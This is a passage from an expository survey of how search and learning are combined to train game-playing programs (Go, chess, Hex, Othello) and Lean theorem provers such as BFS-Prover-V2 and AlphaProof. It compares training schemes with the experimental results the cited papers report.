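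On 5×5 boards, plain MCTS was better than temporal-difference search because it had enough simulations to play almost perfectly. On 15×15, temporal-difference search led by around 500 Elo points with 10,000 simulations each. But its simulations took three to four times as long, and with equal time the two methods were about level on the larger boards.

### A lasting memory and a temporary one

RLGO could learn general knowledge slowly over many games or specific knowledge quickly in one position. Dyna-2, which Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008) introduced in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, does both by keeping two sets of weights. One set is a lasting memory, θ, which learns from real games. The other is a temporary memory, θ̄, which learns from simulations and starts from zero in each game. The search uses their sum:

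Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

Q̄(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ + φ̄(s, a) · θ̄

Here φ and φ̄ list the patterns that each memory uses. In chess, for example, a bishop might be worth 3.5 pawns in the lasting memory. In a closed endgame, where the bishop has little room, the temporary memory might subtract 1, so the search counts it as 2.5.

After a real move the program updates the lasting memory, and after a simulated move it updates the temporary one:

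δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), θ ← θ + α · δ · z

δ̄ = r + Q̄(s′, a′) − Q̄(s, a), θ̄ ← θ̄ + ᾱ · δ̄ · z̄

r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next position and move, and z and z̄ are running records of recently seen patterns, which let earlier positions share the credit.

Dyna-2 trains its lasting memory toward that memory's own next estimate, not the search's estimate. The search affects the lasting memory only by choosing the moves in real games. In the Go experiments it had no effect at all, because the lasting memory was trained on 100,000 self-play games before the matches began. Expert Iteration trains its network on the results of the search, whereas Dyna-2 discards them at the end of the game.

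In matches of 1,000 games against GnuGo, a traditional Go program, RLGO won about 5% with only the lasting memory. It needed 5,000 simulations per move to outperform GnuGo with only the temporary memory, and 2,000 with both. RLGO also played on a public server for 9×9 Go programs. One version added alpha-beta search, the classic chess method, which looks ahead a fixed number of moves and skips lines of play that cannot affect the result.

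| Program | Server rating |
|---|---|
| RLGO, alpha-beta search with the lasting memory only | 1,350 |
| Strongest traditional Go programs | about 1,800 |
| RLGO, Dyna-2 | 2,030 |
| RLGO, Dyna-2 followed by alpha-beta search | 2,130 |
| Strongest MCTS programs | above 2,600 |

RLGO beat traditional programs that had much more Go knowledge, but it was still far weaker than the best MCTS programs, which by then had years of hand-made improvements. Silver, Sutton and Müller also used RLGO's values to initialise new positions in the search tree of one of these programs, MoGo. The lasting memory raised MoGo's win rate against GnuGo from 61% to 68%. The temporary memory gave 67%, so learning during the search brought no extra benefit. MoGo often looks ten or more moves ahead, but the temporary memory is accurate for only about six.

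### Training on every position in the tree

TreeStrap trains its lasting weights directly on the results of the search. *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (Veness, Silver and colleagues, 2009) used it to teach the chess program Meep to evaluate positions. Meep's evaluation H(s) is a weighted sum of 1,812 features, such as the material on the board and the safety of the king. The weights start as small random numbers, and Meep learns by playing against itself.

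Before each move Meep searches to some depth, which gives a value V(s) for the positions in the tree. The program then moves its evaluation of all these positions towards the values that the search found:

θ ← θ + η · Σₛ [V(s) − H(s)] · φ(s)

The sum runs over the whole tree, φ(s) is the list of features, and η is a small step size. The next search, one move later, uses the new weights. If the evaluation learned to match a search of depth D exactly, a search of depth k with the new evaluation would be as good as a search of depth k + D with the old one.

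Alpha-beta search gives only an upper or lower limit for most positions, because it stops searching a line once that line can't affect the result. TreeStrap therefore corrects an evaluation only if it breaks the limit. If the search shows that a position is worth at most 1.2 pawns and the evaluation is 2.0, the error is -0.8. An evaluation of 0.5 is within the limit, so TreeStrap doesn't correct it.

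Veness and colleagues compared TreeStrap with two methods that train on one position per search. RootStrap uses the same target as TreeStrap, but only for the position on the board. TD-Leaf, an earlier method by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, moves the value of the position at the end of the search's best line towards the result of the next search. During training, all the programs had the same thinking time, which included the time for updating weights. They then played a tournament of about 16,000 games. The ratings are relative to an untrained player set at 250 and do not correspond to human ratings.

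| Training method | Positions trained on per search | Best rating |
|---|---|---|
| TreeStrap with alpha-beta search | Whole tree, mostly with limits | 2,157 |
| TreeStrap with a search that skips nothing | Whole tree, with exact values | 1,807 |
| RootStrap with alpha-beta search | One | 1,362 |
| TD-Leaf | One | 1,068 |

Training on the whole tree instead of one position raised the program's rating by about 800 points. A search tree is full of positions that follow from bad moves and seldom occur in real games, but the program has to evaluate them correctly to search well. Go-Exploit's archive of positions from search trees has a similar benefit. Alpha-beta search produces less precise targets than a search that skips nothing, but it did better because it looks further ahead in the same time.

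TreeStrap learned good weights in about a thousand games, or about three and a half days on one machine at five minutes per game. On the Internet Chess Club, Meep's rating ranged from 1,950 to 2,197, which is weak master level. Another version, trained against the commercial program Shredder instead of itself, ranged from 2,154 to 2,338. According to Veness and colleagues, no program had previously learned to play chess at master level from random weights purely by self-play.

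In *Learning a Multi-Player Chess Game with TreeStrap*, Real and Blair applied TreeStrap to Duchess, a chess variant played by two teams on a larger board. They got better results when the program learned the values of the pieces first.

TreeStrap resembles Expert Iteration with each round shortened to a single move. But it learns only values, not a policy for suggesting moves, and it suits a simple evaluation function whose weights can be updated quickly. With a deep network, training on every position in the tree would probably take more computation than the search. AlphaGo Zero trains only on the position at the root of each tree.

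### Adapting a network without a tree

Policy Gradient Search, which Anthony and colleagues tried as an expert for Hex, changes a deep network's weights while it searches. They wanted a search method for games where a tree does not work well. MCTS learns by returning to the same positions many times, so the statistics in its tree never build up if dice or a huge number of possible moves lead to a new position in nearly every simulation.

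At the start of each game, the program copies the trained policy network. In each simulation it chooses the first move with the PUCT rule and draws the later moves from the copy. A simulation stops as soon as its sequence of moves differs from all earlier ones, and the trained value network evaluates the final position, s_L. The program then updates the copy's weights:

θ ← θ + α · V(s_L) · Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

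This is the REINFORCE update with an estimated value in place of the final result. After a simulation that ends with a value of +0.6, the moves of the player with the better position become somewhat more probable in later simulations. In a two-player game, the sign of the value flips for the opponent's moves.

Updating the whole copy of the network would make each simulation take three to four times as much computation as in plain Monte Carlo search. Anthony and colleagues therefore updated only the final layers, which produce the policy. This reduced the computation needed for the updates more than a hundredfold, and the search played better than with full updates for all five 9×9 Hex networks they tested. With a network from the 2017 experiments, updating only the final layers added 430 Elo points to the network's strength, compared with 349 for updating everything.

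MCTS still had a small lead on the larger 13×13 board, where a tree should be harder to fill. With 800 simulations per move, it added 269 points, compared with 239 for Policy Gradient Search and 161 for plain Monte Carlo search. Hex suits MCTS well because it has no dice and a moderate number of moves. The experiments therefore measure how much a program loses by giving up the tree, but not how much it would gain in the games Policy Gradient Search is meant for.

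The adapted copy lasts for one game. To train the lasting network, Anthony and colleagues stored the visit-count targets in a replay buffer of ten million positions, and the network trained on the buffer while new games continued. Policy Gradient Search therefore learns within each game, while play and network training overlap in the loop around it. The program that beat MoHex 2.0 trained this way. The program trained with plain Monte Carlo search won 108 games against MoHex 2.0 and lost 540. Both programs were still improving when training stopped.

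AlphaProof has since adapted its weights to the problem at hand on a much larger scale, using the test-time learning described in the section on theorem proving.

### The three schemes compared

No experiment described so far runs all three schemes on the same game with the same amount of computation. The evidence in the table comes from separate programs, so it is not enough to rank the schemes. The simultaneous scheme has two rows because its two designs share little except timing.

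| Scheme | Who teaches whom | Age of the data | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | A search with the last round's network teaches the next network | Up to a full round, or older if the program keeps earlier positions | Training waits for the searches | Stronger than REINFORCE for equal computing on 9×9 Hex; frequent small rounds beat a few large ones |
| Overlapping | A search with a recent network teaches a network that trains all the time | Anything in the buffer, such as AlphaGo Zero's last 500,000 games | A great deal of search, and the learner and players must keep in step | Superhuman play in Go, and by rough calculation a fifth less time than alternating for Braun's chess program |
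| Simultaneous, search beside the learner | A small fixed search and the game's rewards both teach the network | Fresh, but each example serves only once | Some workers search instead of learning from their own play | PI-A3C beat A3C on small Pommerman boards, over three runs; no comparison with Expert Iteration |
| Simultaneous, learning inside the search | The search's own simulations or values teach the weights that guide it | Fresh, although temporary weights last only for one game | Each simulation or search also has to pay for updating weights | Master-level chess for TreeStrap; 9×9 Go well below the best MCTS programs of the time; slightly weaker than MCTS in Hex |

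## Training with little or no search

Each of the three schemes uses search during training to pick the moves in self-play games and to supply the training targets. A trained program can also search when it plays an opponent. These uses are separate, so a program could train without search and search only in play, which would remove most of the computation in the training loop. REINFORCE trains without search and did worse than Expert Iteration on 9×9 Hex, but it is a crude method, and several later methods do much better.

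### Learning values from one move of lookahead

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, tested a very simple method called approximate value iteration, or AVI. Their program has a value network and no policy network. To choose a move, it tries every legal move, evaluates each resulting position, and takes the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The value of that best move is also the training target:

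target(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) − V(s′)]

Here s′ is the position after move a, and r(s, a) is the result if the move ends the game and 0 otherwise. V(s′) is the network's value for the opponent, who moves next, so it has a minus sign. In the three-move example, where A is worth -0.2, B +0.4 and C 0.0, the target is 0.4.

Exact value iteration applies this formula to every position in a table. Correct values spread backwards from finished games by one move per round, so Connect Four, which lasts at most 42 moves, takes at most 42 rounds to solve. AVI replaces the table with a network and updates only the positions that come up in self-play. In the main experiments, the program played a random move 30% of the time and the move it rated highest otherwise. It stored each position with its target in a buffer of a million positions and trained the network to reduce the squared error.

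AlphaZero trains its value output on final results, which exploratory moves can make worse. AVI's target always uses the best move, even if the program then plays a random one. However, the target depends on the network's own estimates. These estimates can diverge when training combines a neural network, targets built from its own estimates, and games played by a different policy from the one it is learning. Reinforcement learning textbooks call this combination the "deadly triad".

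AVI never diverged in 20 runs on each of two games. Boige and colleagues suggest that the minus sign helps, because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate one move earlier, so errors may partly cancel. They did not test this.

### Perfect players as judges

Because match results show only which of two programs is stronger, Boige and colleagues chose games in which a solver can find the correct value of a position. For Connect Four, which has about 4.5 trillion positions, their solver usually takes less than a tenth of a second. For 7×7 Hex they used the solver in MoHex, the program that Expert Iteration had played against. They also generated artificial game trees from the top down, fixing the correct value of each position before creating the moves that follow it.

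The solvers made three measurements possible. Value error is the average gap between the network's value and the correct value. Regret is how much the correct value drops when the program plays its chosen move. The error rate is the share of games against the perfect player in which the program gets a worse result than the opening position allowed.

Boige and colleagues compared AVI with their own version of AlphaZero, which used the same network plus a policy output and was trained with 32 to 512 simulations per move. In every round, each method collected 16,384 positions and made 256 updates with 256 examples each. Training lasted for 2.4 million updates, or about 154 million positions, each used four times on average. With the amount of data matched, AlphaZero used far more computation per position, since AVI needs at most 7 network evaluations for a Connect Four position and 49 for a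 Hex position.

### More accurate values, and what they were worth

AVI learned more accurate values than AlphaZero in both games, and its lead grew during training. AlphaZero's values improved with more simulations, but even with 512 they were less accurate than AVI's. AVI's regret and error rate were close to those of the strongest AlphaZero versions in Connect Four and lower than those of every AlphaZero version in Hex.

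The two programs also played each other, with AVI looking one move ahead and AlphaZero using 512 simulations. They played every opening from both sides, and a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1.

| | Connect Four | 7×7 Hex |
|---|---|---|
| AVI's average score against AlphaZero | -0.09 ± 0.04 | +0.38 ± 0.09 |
| AVI's network evaluations per move | At most 7 | At most 49 |
| AVI's training time | About 2 hours | About 20 hours |
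| AlphaZero's training time, from 32 to 512 simulations | About 3 hours to 2 days | About 20 hours to 4 days |

Hex has no draws, so a score of +0.38 means that AVI won about 69% of the games. In Connect Four it lost narrowly.

AlphaZero's value error may come partly from how it chose its training moves. It drew moves in proportion to visit counts throughout each game, whereas AlphaGo Zero did so only for the first 30 moves, so random late mistakes affected more of AlphaZero's results. This is probably not the whole explanation, because AlphaZero.jl, an independently written program that reduces the randomness as a game goes on, performed at a similar level in Connect Four to the strongest AlphaZero in the study.

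Boige and colleagues then tested whether the better values would also help a search, by keeping AlphaZero's policy as the prior and replacing its values with AVI's. In both games the error rate fell at every number of simulations they tried. AVI's values also did better in a plain search that examined every move to a fixed depth without using a policy. On the artificial games AVI again had the lower value error. But on deep trees with only two moves per position its decisions were not much better, because MCTS could make up for inaccurate values by searching deeper.

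Othello and 9×9 Go have no practical solver, so AVI's opponent in those games was MiniZero, a published AlphaZero program that used 200 simulations per move. AVI improved steadily in both games but lost to MiniZero when looking only one move ahead. MiniZero, still using 200 simulations, played better with AVI's values than with its own. This combination is useful as a test but not as a practical program, because it must run two networks for each position.

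Boige and colleagues did not test chess or 19×19 Go. Their main measure of computing is the number of network evaluations, with the backward pass in training counted as three. It leaves out the time that MCTS spends building its trees, so it does not measure elapsed time. The training times in the table come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide.

AVI also saves less computation as the number of legal moves rises. In 7×7 Hex, AVI took about as long to train as AlphaZero with 32 simulations. A 19×19 Go position has about 200 legal moves, so each AVI target would need about 200 evaluations, nearly as many as the 225 simulations per move that KataGo averaged early in its training.

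### Valuing every move in one pass

A network that outputs a value for every move at once avoids that problem. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network with a method called KLENT. The network outputs a policy π and a value Q for each move, and the program combines them into a new policy:

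π′(a) ∝ exp([Q(a) + β · log π(a)] / (α + β))

This problem is close to the one that MCTS approximately solves with its visit counts, except that Q comes directly from the network. β keeps the new policy near the old one, and α keeps it from settling on a single move too early. Ota and colleagues set α to 0.03 and β to 0.1. With these values, the prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the three-move example becomes 0.02 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.02 for C, without any simulations. The program samples its moves from π′ and trains its policy to match π′. The target for Q is a weighted mix of later estimates and the final result.

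Ota and colleagues tested the method on five board games. They measured training by the number of simulator evaluations, which counts each time a program computes the position after a move, in a real game or in a search. KLENT needed 75 million evaluations to win half its games on average against fixed reference programs, while Gumbel AlphaZero, the best of the search-based methods, needed 300 million. The researchers then had every program search with 800 simulations per move during play.

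| Game | AlphaZero | Gumbel AlphaZero | KLENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi | 31% | 67% | 63% |
| Gardner Chess | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| 9×9 Go | 7% | 37% | 89% |
| 11×11 Hex | 8% | 47% | 98% |
| Othello | 51% | 47% | 55% |

The figures are win rates against the reference program after training with 800 million simulator evaluations. KLENT's lead was largest in Go and Hex, which have far more legal moves than the other three games. A search-based program uses its evaluations on simulations, so it plays many fewer training games with the same total.

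### MCTS only at test time

Adding search after training is an older idea. In *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning*, Scheiermann and Konen (2022) trained an Othello program that used lookup tables instead of a deep network. Each of its 200 tables covers seven squares of the board and stores a weight for every possible pattern on them. The weights of the patterns present give the value of a position. The program learned over 250,000 self-play games by moving the value of each position towards that of a later one. Training took 1.8 hours on one ordinary processor.

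In play, they added an MCTS of 10,000 simulations, using the learned values both to judge new positions and to calculate the priors. This combination beat Edax, a strong Othello program with adjustable levels, up to level 7, while neither the learned values alone nor plain MCTS could beat it at level 2 or above. The search raised the time per move from under a millisecond to about 1.3 seconds.

Adding search in the same way also helped in other games. In Connect Four, the program won 91 of 100 games without search when it moved first against a nearly perfect opponent, and 99 with 1,000 simulations. On the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, search raised the share of hard scrambles solved from 75% to 100%. On the 3×3×3 cube, the program had solved about 25% of scrambles of seven to nine twists, and search doubled or tripled that rate.

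Scheiermann and Konen also put the search inside training. Running 10,000 simulations per move for all 250,000 Othello games would have taken about half a year per program, so they tried three smaller experiments:

- With the same two hours of training, the versions with more search played far fewer games, down to 120 games with 10,000 simulations, and did not match the program trained without search.
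- With 12,000 games each, the versions with 1,000 and 10,000 simulations trained for 1.2 and 11.5 days. They still did considerably worse at Edax levels 5 to 9 than the original program with its 250,000 games.
- With 250,000 games and 100 simulations per move, training took 2.5 days, about 30 times as long as without search. This program was mostly better, and its win rate at level 8 rose from 34% to 66%.

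Search therefore improved each training game, but not by enough to make up for the extra computing time on this hardware. The program had no policy output to learn from visit counts, so search could help only by improving the games. The results also come from only 16 to 40 games against each level of Edax.

Another Othello program, OLIVAW, followed AlphaZero more closely and searched during training. It beat Edax up to level 10, but it needed 19 volunteers to generate its games and about a month to train.

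### Separating the uses of search

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched MuZero's uses of search on and off one at a time. They tested it on eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three games from the Pac-Man and Atari family, and three tasks with simulated robots. They scaled the scores so that an untrained program gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

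A version that looked only one move ahead to compute its training targets, and chose moves without any search, had a median score of 46.7. The table shows the results of using full tree search for some of these steps.

| Where the program used full search | Median of all tasks | 9×9 Go | Sokoban | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy targets only | 68.5 | 48.8 | 69.4 | 46.0 |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 57.7 |
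| Both | 90.3 | 55.5 | 88.1 | 92.5 |
| Both, and choosing moves in play | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Across the tasks as a whole, search in training brought most of the gain and search in play added little, but Go was an exception. Against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, MuZero won 72% of its Go games with search in play and 40% without it. Go was also the only task with an opponent, who can exploit a mistake that might do no harm in a one-player game. This makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Scheiermann and Konen, who found search in play essential against Edax.

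Training with search trees only two moves deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, though deeper trees did better in both.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MCTS during play with a search that tried every move and ignored the policy. Scores collapsed, even when this search used the real simulator instead of the learned model. MuZero's values were apparently unreliable for positions that its policy would avoid. AVI's values remained reliable in a similar search, probably because the program compares every legal move during training and plays 30% of its moves at random.

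### Paying in training or in play

More search during play can make up for less training, and Jones measured this tradeoff on 9×9 Hex. He trained all his AlphaZero networks with searches of 64 positions, then had them play with searches of 1 to 512 positions. With each tenfold increase in training, a program could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search, down to the minimum of one position.

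For example, suppose a program needs to search 450 positions per move to reach a certain rating. With ten times the training it would need to search 30, and with a hundred times the training it would need to search 2. Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how much the program will play. If the original training used as much compute as a million moves of play with the 450-position search, the tenfold run would use nine million moves' worth more and save 14/15 of the compute on each move. It would reduce total compute after about 9.6 million moves.

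Jones had expected a given gain in playing strength to take much less computation in play than in training. He thinks the rates are similar because a search in play has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions that might arise.

Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the rating by about 500 Elo points, until play was perfect. A program with twice its opponent's training compute therefore won about two games in three. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, but with a significantly smaller gain from each increase.

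The exchange rate may also be worse for long searches in harder games. When Braun raised his chess program's search during play from 100 to 1,000 simulations per move, it gained 469 points. The next tenfold increase added 189 points, and the one after that added 137.

Jones's programs all searched during training, so his result is about how long to train, not whether training needs search. For programs that will play very few games, it supports the approach of Scheiermann and Konen, who kept training short and searched heavily during play.

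### The case for search in training

Hamrick and colleagues found that search can help training by supplying better targets and by choosing better moves. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, the program learned nothing when search only chose the training moves, but scored 69.4 when search supplied the targets. A tree search can show that a move that looks good loses several moves later, while AVI has to pass that information back one position at a time. In Ms. Pac-Man, the better training moves helped more than the better targets, because a program that plays well reaches positions that a weak one never reaches.

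Training can use a search other than MCTS. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) proposes descent, a search designed for training that follows the most promising line first. Like TreeStrap, the method trains on the values in the whole tree.

Programs that play well without search have often been trained on the results of search. BT4, a Leela Chess Zero network analysed in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), plays at grandmaster level using only its policy output, but it was trained on games played with MCTS. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network that reached a blitz rating of 2,895 on the website Lichess without searching during play. Its training data contained 15 billion move values calculated by Stockfish, a calculation that would have taken one processor about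 24 years.

Search-free training has done best in games with hidden information, where a search must consider everything the opponent might be holding. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports human-expert play at Stratego, where players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces, with no search in the learning algorithm. Ataraxos, a newer Stratego program described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), combines a network trained by self-play reinforcement learning with search during play. Its training cost a few thousand dollars in total. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for a real-time strategy game on wins and losses alone, using four GPUs for seven days. It beat the two strongest human players, 189 games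 to 67 and 32 to 18.

In Go and chess, where players can see the whole position, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo all reached superhuman strength by training on search results. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, the most direct attempt to do without search on the full Go board. Like AVI, QZero learns from its own later estimates, but its network values all 362 moves in one pass. It trained for five months on seven GPUs, one playing games and six training the network, whereas AlphaZero used nearly all its chips to play games.

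QZero's first three attempts failed because the network's outputs collapsed to identical values. Three later attempts used the final results of games as targets at the start, and all of them succeeded. Playing without search, the network reached the rank of 5 dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang estimate as an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. That is about 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search, though the ratings come from different pools of opponents. QZero was still improving when they tested it.

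QZero used about 2.9 GPU-years, twice as much as KataGo needed to surpass ELF OpenGo. The comparison is loose because the GPUs differed, and KataGo had Go-specific inputs and searched during play, but it does not suggest that removing search reduced the computation needed to train on the full board. KLENT, however, learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero on 19×19 Go, but Ota and colleagues did not train either program to its limit, and they accept that search-based training may still be better when thousands of GPUs are available.

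## The same loop in theorem proving and language models

The game programs described so far choose among at most a few hundred legal moves, and the rules determine who has won. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, without a list of legal moves, and for most kinds of writing no rule determines whether the result is good. The loop of searching and then imitating the search has worked best in formal mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof.

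### When a move is a piece of text

AlphaGo Zero's network gives a prior to each of its 362 possible moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token strings, too many for any network to list. The search therefore samples a handful of steps from the model and chooses among them. If the model never generates the right step, more simulations will not find it. Root noise doesn't help either, because it only shifts probability among the steps already sampled.

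Each step also takes more computation. A simulation in AlphaGo Zero takes about one network evaluation, while writing a step of 50 tokens takes 50, often in a network with billions of parameters. Searches are therefore much smaller. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 16 to 128 rollouts as typical for mathematical problems, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations for every move.

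According to their survey, tree search helps most where a program can reliably check the final answer, as with a numerical result or code with tests. Reported gains there are routinely 10% to 40% over writing out the model's most probable answer. Essays can't be checked this way, so the search has to rely on another model's score. It is then likely to find candidates that model overrates, just as a Go search prefers a move whose refutation the value network has missed.

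### Why formal proof suits the loop

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs that a computer can verify. A proof consists of commands called tactics. Each tactic acts on a goal, which is a statement still to be proved together with the facts available for proving it. Lean either rejects the tactic with an error or replaces the goal with zero or more new goals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The induction tactic, for example, replaces a claim about all natural numbers with two goals, one for zero and one for the step from n to n + 1. Goals therefore correspond to positions in a board game, and tactics correspond to moves.

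Checking each step makes search far more productive. Suppose a proof needs five tactics, and the model writes the right one 30% of the time. The chance of writing the whole proof in one attempt is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If Lean rejected every wrong tactic immediately and the program could try three times at each step, the chance would be (1 − 0.7³)⁵, or about 12%, using at most 15 tactics. Real proofs are harder because Lean rejects only invalid tactics, so a valid tactic that leads nowhere stays in the search and uses up some of the available tries.

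A prover also lacks the equally strong opponent and endless supply of new positions that self-play gives a Go program. Someone has to supply the theorems, and the prover learns nothing from those it cannot prove. The usual source is autoformalisation, in which a language model translates problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. Mistranslations do limited harm, because the prover can still learn from a correct proof of the wrong statement.

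*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces the use of expert iteration in Lean to 2022 work by Polu and colleagues.

### BFS-Prover-V2

*Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes BFS-Prover-V2, a theorem prover that alternates between tree search and training. In each round, the current model runs about 10 million tree searches on about 3 million statements, mostly autoformalised competition problems. The researchers then train the model on the steps of the proofs it found, and the new model guides the next round of searches.

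The program uses best-first search instead of MCTS. It keeps a list of the proof states it has reached, takes the most promising one, samples three tactics for it, runs them in Lean, and adds the resulting states to the list. It has no value network, and instead ranks each state by the probabilities the model gave to the tactics that led there, corrected for the length of the path. Without this correction, multiplying the probabilities would favor short paths. For example, four tactics with a probability of 0.5 each multiply to about 0.06, less than a single tactic with a probability of 0.2.

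Only tactics in a finished proof become training examples, so a failed search adds none. The training target is just the chosen tactic, without visit counts to show how close the alternatives were.

Training on every successful tactic soon stops helping, so Xin and colleagues filter the tactics by perplexity, which they measure as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each one. They drop the tactics with the lowest perplexity, which are obvious steps that the model would have written anyway. They also drop those with the highest, because many turned out on inspection to be clumsy, such as a powerful general-purpose tactic with a string of needless arguments on a simple problem. The filter adapts as the model learns, because a step that had high perplexity in one round may be routine a few rounds later.

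Braun's chess program does the opposite and trains more often on positions where the network and the search disagree. The difference makes sense because visit counts come from comparing moves, so a disagreement often means that the search found a better move. A finished proof shows only that its steps work, without showing that they are better than other steps.

Even with the filter, progress stalls after some rounds as the model settles into a few habitual styles of proof. Xin and colleagues then retrain it in three stages:

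1. The current model solves all the problems from earlier rounds again, and often finds shorter and more direct proofs.
2. A stricter version of the filter discards most of the steps in these proofs.
3. A fresh copy of the general pretrained model trains from the beginning on what is left.

The new model is weaker at first, but within a few rounds it passes the old one's best result. Xin and colleagues' results jump after each retraining, but their curve doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the retraining. They also enlarged the model from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters during the run.

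The prover was tested on miniF2F, which has problems from mathematical olympiads and undergraduate courses, and on ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. The figures count a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeded.

| Prover | miniF2F test set | ProofNet test set |
|---|---|---|
| First version of BFS-Prover, 7 billion parameters | 73.0% | not given |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 82.4% | not given |
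| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | 86.1% | 41.4% |
| The same with a planner | 95.1% | not given |

The planner is a general reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which breaks a theorem into intermediate statements. Several copies of the prover work on one statement at a time, and each proved statement can be used in proving the rest. If the provers get stuck, the planner receives a list of what they have proved and makes a new plan. This added nine points without further training of the prover.

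### OptProver and the value of a model's own proofs

In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the smaller BFS-Prover-V2 model the mathematics of optimisation, which deals with convex functions and the convergence of algorithms. They first trained it on about 40,000 proof steps from Lean versions of two textbooks. The model got worse, even after they removed the steps it predicted least well. It had learned to write valid tactics in the textbooks' style, but these often didn't advance the proof, and they displaced tactics it already used well.

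They then returned to expert iteration. The model searched for its own proofs of theorems from the textbooks, from Lean's mathematical library and from about 7,000 translated exercises, and trained on those it found. On their benchmark of 400 optimisation problems, two rounds raised the share solved in a single attempt from 13.25% to 28.75%, and the share solved within 32 attempts from 32% to 50%. Most of the gain came in the first round, and later rounds added less and less. Li and colleagues think the model quickly became able to solve the easy and moderate problems in the first round, leaving mainly long proofs in which any early mistake makes the whole proof fail.

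A textbook proof passes through states the model would rarely reach by itself, which is the problem DAgger addresses. A proof from the model's own search consists of steps it can already produce.

Li and colleagues also made use of the search's failures. One of their problems is to prove, for positive numbers u and v, that

Σᵢ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ) ≥ 0

A tactic that splits off Σ vᵢ is valid, and the model can easily show that this sum is not negative. But the rest can be negative (it is -1 for a single pair u = v = 1), so the proof can never be finished. Ordinary expert iteration never penalises such a tactic, because it trains only on successes.

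The remedy was a round of preference training. At each state on a successful proof, the model learned to prefer the successful tactic to others from the same state that had caused errors or used up the search budget. Some of the rejected tactics might have worked with more time, so the training also favored steps that finish quickly. The best version solved 37.75% of the problems in one attempt and 55.25% in 32. It also solved 49 problems from ProofNet, up from 42, and did as well as before on miniF2F with 32 attempts.

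### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is closer to AlphaZero because it has a value output and searches with a form of MCTS. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes how a version of the Gemini language model translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs of the formal statements and trained on each proof that Lean verified. This training helped it with harder statements.

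*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents an open version of this design that closely follows AlphaProof's search. At a goal, the program needs only one tactic that works, but if that tactic leaves several goals, it has to prove all of them. The reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree, so the value output estimates how many steps the longest remaining branch will take. Suppose a tactic leaves two goals that need 2 and 6 more steps. Its value is −(1 + 6) = −7, and the easier goal doesn't affect it. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026), AlphaProof's search works on the hardest subgoal first. This makes sense because one unprovable goal makes the whole tactic useless.

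A game program searches again after every move, but AlphaProof runs a single search for each theorem. During that search, it keeps sampling new tactics for goals in the tree, so it can still find a tactic that was missing from the first few samples.

A component called the matchmaker serves the same purpose as an evenly matched opponent in self-play. It picks the theorems to attempt, giving less weight to those the prover has proved several times in a row and those it has never proved.

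AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because even a random game ends with a winner. Random text almost never forms a valid tactic, so a prover that started this way would have nothing to learn from. Kripner and Straka first trained their network on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Lean's library. The loop then ran for 45 hours on eight GPUs and two CPU machines. The final program solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems, with 16 attempts per problem, using less than one ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing.

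Kripner and Straka also found that sampling moves instead of listing them can produce duplicates. In one run, the model proposed the same tactic more than once at 32% of the goals, which left the search with fewer options. Limiting how many samples could begin with the same token raised the success rate by 2.0 percentage points when the program had only 16 simulations. Choosing candidates carefully helps most when the search is short, as with the Gumbel methods in games.

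#### The 2024 Olympiad and training on variants

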